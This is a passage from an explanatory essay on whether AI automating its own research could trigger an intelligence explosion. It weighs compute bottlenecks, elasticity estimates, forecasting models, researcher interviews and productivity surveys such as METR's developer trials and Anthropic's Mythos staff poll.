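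In the same reply, Davidson imagines unlimited AI researchers doing the arithmetic of a training run in their heads, with no need for an experiment. He accepts that this is not feasible. AI researchers also run on chips, and reasoning through a calculation takes far more chips than running it directly. Still, the example shows that an r below 0 cannot hold in the most extreme case.

He also objects that Epoch has to extrapolate too far. Most studies cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would multiply thinking by thousands or more. This undermines any precise prediction from the manufacturing data. It also undermines predictions from the more favourable values of r that Davidson prefers, because r itself could fall as thinking outgrew experiments.

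The studies also count workers but don't cover what happens when workers become smarter or think faster. Davidson expects bottlenecks to limit these gains less than the gains from extra staff. This is more convincing for intelligence than for speed. A researcher who thinks faster does more thinking in a day, but the formula already counts that as a larger L, so she faces the same ceiling. A researcher with better taste may choose experiments from which she learns twice as much. That is like having twice as many chips, so it doubles K and raises the ceiling. Extra speed raises the ceiling only if thinking longer about each experiment leads to better choices.

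Davidson also argues that research depends on the number of experiments, and that better algorithms increase that number without new chips because each experiment needs less compute. In the formula, cutting the compute per experiment to a tenth raises the ceiling at r = −0.4 from about 6 to about 57. This changes the argument more than any of his other replies, because Epoch's ceiling exists only if the number of experiments is fixed.

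A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, meaning tests close in size to the largest current training runs. If each takes 1% of a company's compute, the company can run only a hundred at a time, however efficient its algorithms become. Davidson replies that companies may be able to extrapolate from smaller tests. He also points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

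The historical point is useful but not conclusive, because companies also hired many more researchers over those years, which could have made up for a shortage of large experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many improvements help only at large scale, small tests will miss them. But the gap could also exist because researchers looked for improvements suited to the large models they were building. With fixed compute, they might have looked for different improvements.

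Davidson also finds the ceilings implied by the economic estimates implausibly low. He considered, and discussed with AI researchers, what a company could do with unlimited thinking. It could stop failing experiments early, design better ones and improve all the software it uses. He concluded that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so r is probably between −0.2 and 0. This range for r assumes that a is 0.5. If a is 0.3, even the manufacturing value of r allows progress 20 times faster than today's, so a person could agree with Davidson about the ceiling and with Epoch about r. The ceiling is also Davidson's own judgement, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low one.

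His last reply is that AI can improve in several ways, and a company needs only one that avoids the bottleneck. It might improve the programs that help a model use tools, for example, or have its models produce their own training data. The company would put its effort wherever thinking helped most. This makes an early acceleration more likely, but it has less bearing on how long the acceleration would last, because the methods that need few experiments may run out of improvements first.

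Together, the replies make a good case against copying a number from manufacturing, but they do not supply another one. Davidson very tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines this as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, so a company can double it with twice as many chips or with algorithms that need half as many. It has recently grown about tenfold a year, so his definition requires about five years of progress in one.

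He also expects bottlenecks to matter little early on, arguing that values of r between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until thinking has grown about 100,000-fold. The formula supports this only loosely, because with 1,000 times as much thinking, progress is already 10 times faster at r = −0.2 but 32 times faster at r = 0.

### A simulation with no ceiling from compute

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when AI takes over all of a company's AI research. They hold experimental compute constant and set r to 0, so the fixed compute slows progress but never caps it. Better software gives the company more thinking, which further improves the software.

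The results depend mainly on three uncertain quantities:

- The initial speed-up in software progress, which they put between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8, partly on the basis of interviews with AI researchers.
- The returns to research, which they put between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before.
- The room left for improvement, which they put at between 6 and 16 further tenfold gains in efficiency.

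Forethought reports a roughly 60% chance that the feedback would fit at least three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would fit at least ten. For four months instead of a year, the chances fall to about 40% and 10%. Davidson and Houlden consider the exact figures unreliable, but they take seriously the broader finding that progress could easily be three times faster over a year and is unlikely to be 30 times faster.

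Much of this result seems to come from the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. A company that became eight times faster and stayed at that pace would make that much software progress in nine months. At r = −0.4, the 900-fold increase in thinking makes progress only 4.8 times faster, so the company would need 15 months. About 60% of the range they assume for the initial speed-up lies above sixfold, and a steady sixfold speed-up is enough to finish within a year.

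The simulation also leaves out two kinds of waiting. First, it measures compute by quantity and sets no minimum time for a training run, although the broad finding survives in a variant where the company spends part of its software gains on making training faster. Second, people never pause the work to understand a new system, make sure that it is safe or assess legal risks. If human checking kept taking one day for every ten days of the original research cycle, progress could become at most ten times faster, even if thinking and tests were instant.

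### Feedback as a chain of elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strongly each part of the research process responds to the part before it. They measure this as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%, which is also called an elasticity but is simpler than the elasticity of substitution. They avoid choosing a production function because they think nobody yet understands how people, AI systems and experiments combine.

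Better algorithms affect the rate of further improvement in two ways. One is direct, and usually shows diminishing returns, since the easiest improvements come first. The other goes through AI itself, because better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements. To find the strength of this second loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along it. Progress keeps accelerating without more staff or chips if

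direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capabilities × effect of capabilities on the rate of improvement) > 1

Suppose, with invented numbers, that algorithms 1% better make AI 0.5% more capable, and that each 1% of extra capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.8%. The loop through AI then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. If the direct effect is 0.5, the total is 0.9, and progress gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful in research and the 0.8 rises to 1.2, the total becomes 1.1 and progress accelerates.

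A shortage of one input can stop progress from accelerating. In Davidson's formula, with a at 0.5, another 1% of thinking initially makes progress 0.5% faster. After thinking has grown 900-fold, another 1% adds only 0.06% at r = −0.4 and 0.2% at r = −0.2, but still adds 0.5% at r = 0. A company's AI researchers could improve rapidly with little effect on progress, because all their ideas would be waiting to be tested on the same chips.

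For this reason, fully automating AI research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, contrary to Good's original claim. An explosion also doesn't require full automation, since the total can exceed 1 while people still do part of the work. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that today's loops are too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

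### Why acceleration may come in spurts

AI will probably help more with some parts of its own development than with others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that process's compute use to a tenth, total compute falls to 55% of what it was, so training becomes 1.8 times more efficient. Cutting it to a hundredth raises the gain only to 1.98, and no further improvement to that process can take it past 2. Progress speeds up at first and then stalls until AI can help with the other process.

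A spurt can also end because little room for improvement remains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses half the chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by factors of hundreds or thousands and may continue to.

AI will probably help most where testing an idea takes little time and computing. An engineer who wants to make a finished model cheaper to run can change the program and time it within minutes. Testing whether a new model architecture is better may take a large training run. The early gains may therefore come from quick tests and be a poor guide to the pace of research once those gains run out.

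The same difference could limit the acceleration to a few fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities. AI might therefore keep improving at programming, mathematics and games, where a computer can check the answer, but improve slowly at work that takes months to judge. Narrow progress could still spread, for instance if an AI system working on algorithms found a way for models to learn from much less data.

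### Coding, experiments and research taste

Davidson's formula combines all of researchers' mental work into one quantity, L. The AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in December 2025, separates coding from research taste. The group's previous model had no term for experimental compute, and adding one pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding by about a year.

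In the new model, AI takes over more coding tasks as it becomes more capable. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another (r = −2), so those that still need people limit the gains from automating the others. Coding labour then combines with experimental compute to determine how many experiments the company can run. For this step the median value of r is about −0.15, close to the upper end of the economic estimates, and the plausible range includes 0. The forecasters' 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up progress is 2 to 201 times.

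The model multiplies the number of experiments by research taste, so an AI system that learned twice as much from each experiment would double the pace of research on the same chips. The ceiling that limits gains from faster coding does not apply to taste. This quantifies the difference between smarter and faster researchers. Once AI has automated coding, writing code still faster adds less and less, and continued acceleration without more chips depends mainly on taste.

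The assumptions about taste are hard to check. In the model, the best researcher in a thousand is 3.7 times better than the median one at getting value from experiments, and the same relationship extends to AI systems far beyond any person. For example, a researcher three times as far above the median would be about 50 times better. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, improvements in taste alone produce accelerating progress in 38% of simulations. In his median case, each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the last, so acceleration also requires more compute.

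Thomas Kwa reduced the model's 33 parameters to eight in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. He left out research taste and allowed no substitution between tasks. By Amdahl's law, the staff then finish their work twice as fast when AI can do half their tasks, and 100 times as fast when it can do 99%.

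Between labour and compute, however, Kwa set r to 0, which puts no ceiling on the speedup from more thinking. He argued that this hardly matters because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he considers. With equal weights, a 10-fold increase in thinking makes progress 2.9 times faster at r = −0.15 and 3.2 times faster at r = 0, so the choice makes little difference. With a 100-fold increase, progress is 6.8 and 10 times faster, so the choice matters more. His median forecast of 99% automation in 2032 also assumes that companies keep adding chips and staff, so it does not show that AI could accelerate progress on fixed hardware.

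The choice of function also matters within a single researcher's job. In a later note, METR (2026) applies the same family of functions to code and to everything else researchers produce. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her time on coding and AI multiplies her code output by ten. Her research becomes 2.5 times as productive under the Cobb-Douglas function, which assumes she can use extra code in place of other work, but only 1.6 times as productive under Amdahl's law.

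### When AI can do the work but there are too few copies

Even an AI that could do every research task would need chips to run on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much of that work it gets done with a given amount of compute. In simpler economic models, enough weak researchers can replace one strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

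If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. With Tadepalli's central elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, unlimited AI labour would raise output at most 6-fold when AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold when it can do 90%. This ceiling rises as AI becomes able to do more tasks, whereas in Davidson's formula a and r stay the same. But if only capability improves, a company spreads the same chips over more tasks. If it has 1,000 researchers and its chips can do the work of another 1,000, it gets at most 2,000 researchers' worth of work, however many tasks AI can do.

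Self-sustaining acceleration requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and the slower one limits the pace. Tadepalli expresses each as a return to research that must exceed 1. From recent trends, he estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the inputs to span the published estimates and the data are poor. His finding that efficiency is the tighter limit is more robust and holds in 80% of the simulations.

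This shifts attention from how many research tasks AI can do, which most forecasts emphasise, to how quickly AI gets cheaper to run. But Tadepalli's model does not include experimental compute, so it cannot be used to answer Epoch's objection. It also accounts for the possibility that AI acquires better research taste than any person only as a gain in efficiency.

Adding experiments could easily reverse the result for efficiency, since 1.07 is so close to 1. Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally, with r at 0, and both grew at the same rate in the past. If experimental compute then stopped growing, the return to efficiency would fall by half, to about 0.5, and progress would slow. If better algorithms reduced the compute needed for experiments as fast as they reduced the compute needed to run AI researchers, the return would rise back to 1.07. Whether progress accelerates would then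 depend on whether companies can learn what they need from experiments that use less compute or must keep running tests near the size of their largest models.

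## What AI researchers expect and what they report

People who run experiments at AI companies are well placed to estimate how much extra thinking speeds up research, which economic models require. A few of them have estimated how fast they could work if thinking were almost unlimited. Many more technical workers have reported how much today's AI tools help them.

### Thirty copies of everyone, thinking thirty times faster

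Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a company like the one in Davidson and Houlden's scenario, with 30 AI copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast as the employee. The copies had the employee's skills and could do anything a person can do with a computer. The company had extra chips to run them, but its compute for experiments and training kept growing at the usual rate.

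The interviewers asked each researcher to choose a past project that had taken at least a month and estimate how much faster it would have gone. They then asked how soon the company would make several years' worth of normal progress.

| Researcher | Speed-up of one project | Normal progress and the time it would take | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4–5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5; 2–2.5; 3 |
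| 2 | 2–10 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8–11, possibly far more | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3–4 | 10; 2.5–3.3 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1–2 | 3; 5–10 |

Forethought summarises these answers as a 2- to 20-fold speed-up in progress, although Researcher 1's answer for three years is 1.5-fold. Even the highest answer is below the 30-fold speed-up that Davidson's formula gives for 900 times as much thinking when r is 0.

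Most of the researchers said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so more thinking would not bring an enormous speed-up. Another could list many things to improve, from the model's architecture to the choice of training data, but would still need compute to test them. More staff could also get in each other's way, for instance by having to review one another's code.

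The five disagreed about whether the acceleration would last. By Researcher 4's estimates, the company would make three years of progress in under four months, but would then need about three years to make the next seven years' worth. By Researcher 5's estimates, the first three years of progress would take a year and the next seven at most one more. One interviewee expected diminishing returns once the company had made the readily available improvements, unless compute grew to match. Another thought that a breakthrough like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would probably come within three to ten years and encourage exploratory research, which abundant thinking would greatly speed up.

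### Better experiments and smaller tests

The interviewers also asked about ways to get more out of the same compute. Most of the estimates below are speed-ups of the experimental part of a project, but some in the last column are for the whole project.

| Researcher | No bugs | Better experiment design | Smaller tests where possible | Better use of staff and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
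| 2 | 1.5–2 | Less than from fixing bugs | More than from fixing bugs | About the same as from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 2–5 | 2–4 | 10 | 10–100 |
| 4 | 2–5 | 2–5 | Very large | Little |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.1–1.15 | 1.15–1.2 | 1.05 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the same people's estimates of overall progress. Researcher 5's four gains multiply to about 1.5 at most, so the speed-up of 5 to 10 times that this researcher expected would have to come mainly from other sources, such as better ideas. Researcher 3's gains multiply to at least 400, but that researcher expected progress to be only 20 times faster.

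Researchers disagree about bugs partly because they define them differently. A broad definition includes experiments that run perfectly but are designed to answer a misguided question, and one researcher expected a significant gain from avoiding such mistakes. Ordinary coding errors are more common in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. Coding errors waste little time in large training runs because engineers usually find them in smaller runs first.

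Those who expected little from better experiment design thought that competent people already choose experiments well. One added that noise in the results limits how good anyone's choices can be, and that past experiments are a limited guide to new ones. Others expected more, because AI copies could read the entire research literature and exchange ideas quickly. One suggested that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that the copies might find more of them.

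Small experiments could gain the most from faster AI, since writing their code usually takes longer than running them. But they are proxies for larger, more reliable tests, and a researcher warned that some techniques work only in large models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A company that tried it only on small models could have abandoned one of the most useful techniques in the field. Choosing the size of each test carefully would reduce this risk.

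Some improvements need little compute. One researcher gave the example of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose. This researcher thought that a shortage of talent limits fine-tuning more than a shortage of chips, and that AI researchers could therefore create many more specialised models.

The interviewers found all five researchers through their professional networks and consider them most representative of people who expect fairly rapid progress. None of the five had worked in a company like the imagined one. Their reasons are therefore more useful than their numerical estimates, especially their agreement that experiments would be the main constraint.

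### Replacing typical researchers with the best ones

Forethought also reports a survey of eight AI researchers by Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, his colleague at the AI Futures Project. They asked how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the top employee instead of the median one. The median answer was six times.

With no extra chips, much of this gain would have to come from better research taste. Six is also within the range the interviewees gave for 900 times as much thinking. If both sets of answers are roughly right, better taste could save a company about as much testing as a very large increase in speed and staff.

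Eight guesses are weak evidence for this. In the AI Futures Project's own model, the gap between top and median researchers is only 3.7 times, though this covers research taste alone. People also recognise top researchers by their results, which depend partly on luck and on how many chips a researcher can use. Replacing everyone at a company with copies of its best researcher would not bring better luck or more chips.

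### What workers report about today's tools

In an earlier staff survey at Anthropic, employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. They spent slightly less time on each kind of task and produced considerably more.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked about speed and value separately, because more output may not mean proportionally more value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. On one value question, the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

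METR gives an example of how AI can speed up work much more than it raises the work's value. An academic spends a tenth of the week building a website with AI, which would have taken 30 times as long without it, and does everything else at the normal pace. Without AI, the same work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so the academic is 3.9 times as fast. But few academics would have spent three weeks on the website, and the research has hardly sped up.

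Even the answers about value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI. METR's own staff, who knew how unreliable such estimates can be, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It found public work by only two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

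The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic describes the model's abilities and risks, gives a much higher figure. Technical staff reported being about four times as productive as they would be without AI. This is a geometric mean, an average that limits the influence of very high answers. METR describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people.

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research objects that Anthropic did not publish the question it asked. A fourfold gain might mean that AI helps as much as making everyone work four times faster, or as much as hiring four times as many people, which is worth much less. It might only mean that the week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, including tasks that were hardly worth doing. Redwood's low-confidence guess is that AI helps as much as making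 everyone work about 1.55 times faster.

Anthropic's experience gives some support to this concern. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspects these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they did with its previous model.

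### Self-reports and measured times

METR had already found a large gap between how AI affected developers' speed and how they thought it did. From February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI was making them faster, and overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

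The slowdown is out of date because developers have since adopted agents that can carry out whole tasks, but the misjudgement is still relevant to the surveys. METR knows of no other study that has compared people's estimates with measurements of their work.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The original developers took 18% less time with AI (between 38% less and 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (between 15% less and 9% more). Both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

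METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do without AI. The timings were less reliable too, since some developers worked on other things while they waited for an agent.

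An invented example shows how much such a trial could miss. A developer has ten tasks that would each take a day without AI. With AI, she does seven of them 5% faster and the other three ten times faster, but she submits only the seven to the trial. The trial measures a speed-up of 1.05. Her whole workload takes seven days instead of ten, a speed-up of 1.4, which is enough to reach the bottom of the range in METR's survey.

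METR thinks the trial probably understated the true gain, though the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the error. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated an overall speed-up of 6%. The speed-up was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained the most. Large gains were therefore uncommon in the submitted work, though they could have been common in the work developers held back.

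### From faster staff to faster progress

Anthropic estimates that even if its staff really were four times as productive, its overall progress would be less than twice as fast, because promising ideas need testing at scale, which takes compute. It adds that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, as in a Cobb-Douglas function, and a 40-fold gain doubles the pace, then a fourfold gain would make progress only 1.3 times as fast.

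Redwood Research gets a higher figure from a similar calculation. It assumes that making staff four times faster, with the same compute, multiplies the pace of AI research by 4^0.55, or about 2.15. It also attributes a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which it assumes don't speed up. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the original pace would require staff to be about 5.3 times faster.

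The estimated speedup depends heavily on the exponent. Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, so a fourfold gain would make progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast. Even at 0.3, making staff 21 times faster would double progress, so Anthropic's 40-fold figure is hard to explain if its survey measured speed in this sense. The figure makes more sense if respondents exaggerated. If staff are effectively 1.55 times faster, as Redwood guesses, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast.

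Anthropic found a similar gap when it investigated particular claims. In the first weeks of internal use, staff several times credited Mythos Preview with an independent major research contribution. The contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic's later system card for Mythos 5 rates it well below the company's human engineers at automated AI research. The company has an interest in these judgements, since it sells Claude and its safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a critical threshold.

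Self-reports also affect estimates of whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reported gains to estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, has recently raised research productivity by about 9%. Self-sustaining acceleration would require about 15% per point. If engineers overstate their gains, the true figure is further below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues consider the size of the reported gains hard to interpret but the upward trend clear. AI companies have started to measure automated research in other ways, though OpenAI calls its own efforts preliminary.

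Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to learn more, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would still be guesses, but managers would have to compare the value of more thinking with the value of more experiments. Employees don't have to make that comparison when they estimate their own productivity.

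## Estimates from AI companies' spending and staffing

AI companies divide their budgets between staff and compute, and their past choices may show how easily one can replace the other. Computing has become far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Companies should have bought much more compute per employee if it is a good substitute for staff, but hardly any more if each researcher needs a fixed amount.

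Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff is 1, companies use ten times as much compute per employee and divide their spending as before. If it is 2, they use a hundred times as much, so compute takes a larger share of the budget. If it is 0.5, they use only about three times as much, and compute's share shrinks.

### Two answers from the same companies

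Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this reasoning to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data cover 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024, 11 of them from DeepMind. They assume that each company buys the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do, which leads to the equation

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/c) + constant

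K is research compute, L is the number of staff, w is their pay and c is the price of a unit of compute. The elasticity, σ, is the slope of the line relating the mix of inputs to their relative price. Each company has its own constant, so the estimate comes from changes within companies over time, not lasting differences between them.

The regression gives an elasticity of 2.58. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data. This elasticity corresponds to an r of 0.61 in the production function used earlier, which means the gains from thinking have no upper limit. With equal weights, 900 times as much thinking would make progress about 300 times faster. None of the five researchers interviewed about a similar scenario expected a speedup close to that.

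Whitfill and Wu then considered the case where only near-frontier experiments count. They estimated how many a company can run by dividing its research compute by its training compute. If a company can learn as much from tests a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many, but this doesn't affect the estimate as long as the factor stays constant. The estimated elasticity between staff and near-frontier experiments was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra thinking adds nothing unless the number of experiments grows with it.

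The same history can produce both answers, depending on whether we count compute or near-frontier experiments. At an invented company, compute becomes ten times cheaper, pay and headcount stay the same, and research compute and training compute both grow 100-fold. Compute per employee has risen 100-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative price, so the elasticity is 2. But a near-frontier experiment now needs 100 times as much compute, so it costs ten times as much as before. The company still runs the same number of these experiments per employee despite the higher price, so the elasticity is 0.

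If the elasticity is above 1, a software intelligence explosion is possible if the returns to research are also high enough. If it is below 1, the speedup from more thinking is limited, and progress could keep accelerating only if each improvement in algorithms made the next one sufficiently easier to find. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

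Better algorithms relieve a shortage of near-frontier experiments only if a company keeps its best model at the same capability for a while and uses the savings to run more tests. The second estimate is therefore most relevant to a company that keeps improving its best model.

### The ratio of research to training compute

Much of the data is guesswork. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and some of the pay figures come from job postings and salary websites. The estimates of research compute are the weakest, because companies rarely disclose it. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

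Epoch AI examined OpenAI's spending in the same year. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute, but it had spread the research cost over several years, so Epoch assumes the full research cost was $2 billion. Epoch combines training and research into $5 billion of research and development because it is not known how OpenAI separates them.

According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The other 90% at OpenAI, which people often describe as spending on experiments, also paid for producing synthetic data and training models that the company never released. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so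 their share of the actual computing is probably lower than their share of spending.

On these figures, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed it spent a third as much. This error would not bias their estimates if the true ratio was always nine. Multiplying every value of K by 27 adds the same amount to every value of ln K, which changes the regression's constant but not its slope. The ratio could also differ between companies without causing bias, because each company has its own constant.

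Both estimates can be biased if the ratio of research compute to training compute changes over time. Suppose the invented company's research compute grew only 11-fold while its training compute grew 100-fold. The elasticity for raw compute would fall from 2 to 1.05. The number of near-frontier experiments the company ran would fall to a ninth of its earlier level while their price rose tenfold, so the second elasticity would rise from 0 to 0.95. This ninefold drift would remove almost all of the disagreement between the estimates. A drift in the other direction would increase it.

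Such changes are plausible. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, yet the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. The ratio of research compute to final training compute therefore probably rose a good deal in that year, which is just outside the period covered by Whitfill and Wu's data.

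The assumption is especially damaging to the second estimate. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. That number is supposed to vary, and when it doesn't, the regression depends entirely on headcount. In the regression, companies with a given amount of training compute did not employ fewer people when staff were more expensive relative to chips. A company hiring quickly for other reasons, such as launching a product, would produce the same pattern.

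Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions in several ways.

| Version | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences on pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

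They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, while 2.58 is above it. With equal weights, 900 times as much thinking would make progress 15 times faster if the elasticity is 0.89 and 300 times faster if it is 2.58. Calculating the price of compute differently is enough to produce this change, so the figure of 2.58 deserves little confidence.

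The data also come from a decade in which compute became abundant relative to staff. Using AIs as researchers would reverse this by making thinking abundant relative to compute. The regression assumes that the elasticity is the same in both directions, which nobody has tested.

### Whether small experiments predict large ones

A shortage of near-frontier experiments would matter much less if small models were a reliable guide to large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small language models with and without improvements from the past decade. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but the improvements tested in the small models gave less than a tenfold gain. Multiplying the individual gains also predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, while the combined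 improvements achieved only 7.9-fold.

The proposed explanation is that a few improvements become more valuable as models grow. In a comparison with the transformer, the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets gives an early transformer a 352-fold advantage.

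A second improvement changed how developers divided compute between larger models and more data. It gave another 3.7-fold gain at the scale of 2023. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The other improvements each helped by about the same factor at every size the team tested.

These totals rely on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out in a 2026 review of software progress that the team extended the trend to about 100,000 times the compute used in the LSTM experiments, or more. The study also didn't test improvements in training data, which may have contributed a large share of recent progress. It is better evidence that the value of an improvement can depend on scale than of the size of that effect.

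Of the two big improvements, the transformer would have been easier to identify with small tests. It was already several times more efficient in tiny models, so a researcher would have underestimated its advantage but still chosen it. Training the transformer and the design it replaced at several sizes would have shown the gap widening. The mistake about data was harder to catch because the faulty rule itself came from scaling experiments. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models in those experiments.

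The opposite error also occurs. According to Epoch's review, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale and fail at large scale. A large test can catch such an idea, though running it takes compute, whereas an idea that works only in large models may never get a large test.

This evidence also weakens Forethought's point that algorithmic progress did not slow as near-frontier experiments became scarcer. Measured progress can continue even when researchers find nothing new, because larger training runs get more out of old ideas. Progress may therefore have looked steady because companies kept buying chips. In one calculation by Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever-larger transformers improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs but shows no improvement when compared with slightly simpler transformers.

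Training compute could therefore also be a bottleneck. On fixed hardware, a company might find good ideas that help only in models larger than it can train. Epoch's review concludes that this makes a software intelligence explosion less likely, though still possible. It also gives reasons to doubt the bottleneck, since capabilities improved over the year before the review without much growth in training compute. Better data may explain this, and it may be useful without ever-larger models.

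### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the quantities in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

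To do this, they rewrite the condition as a product of three quantities:

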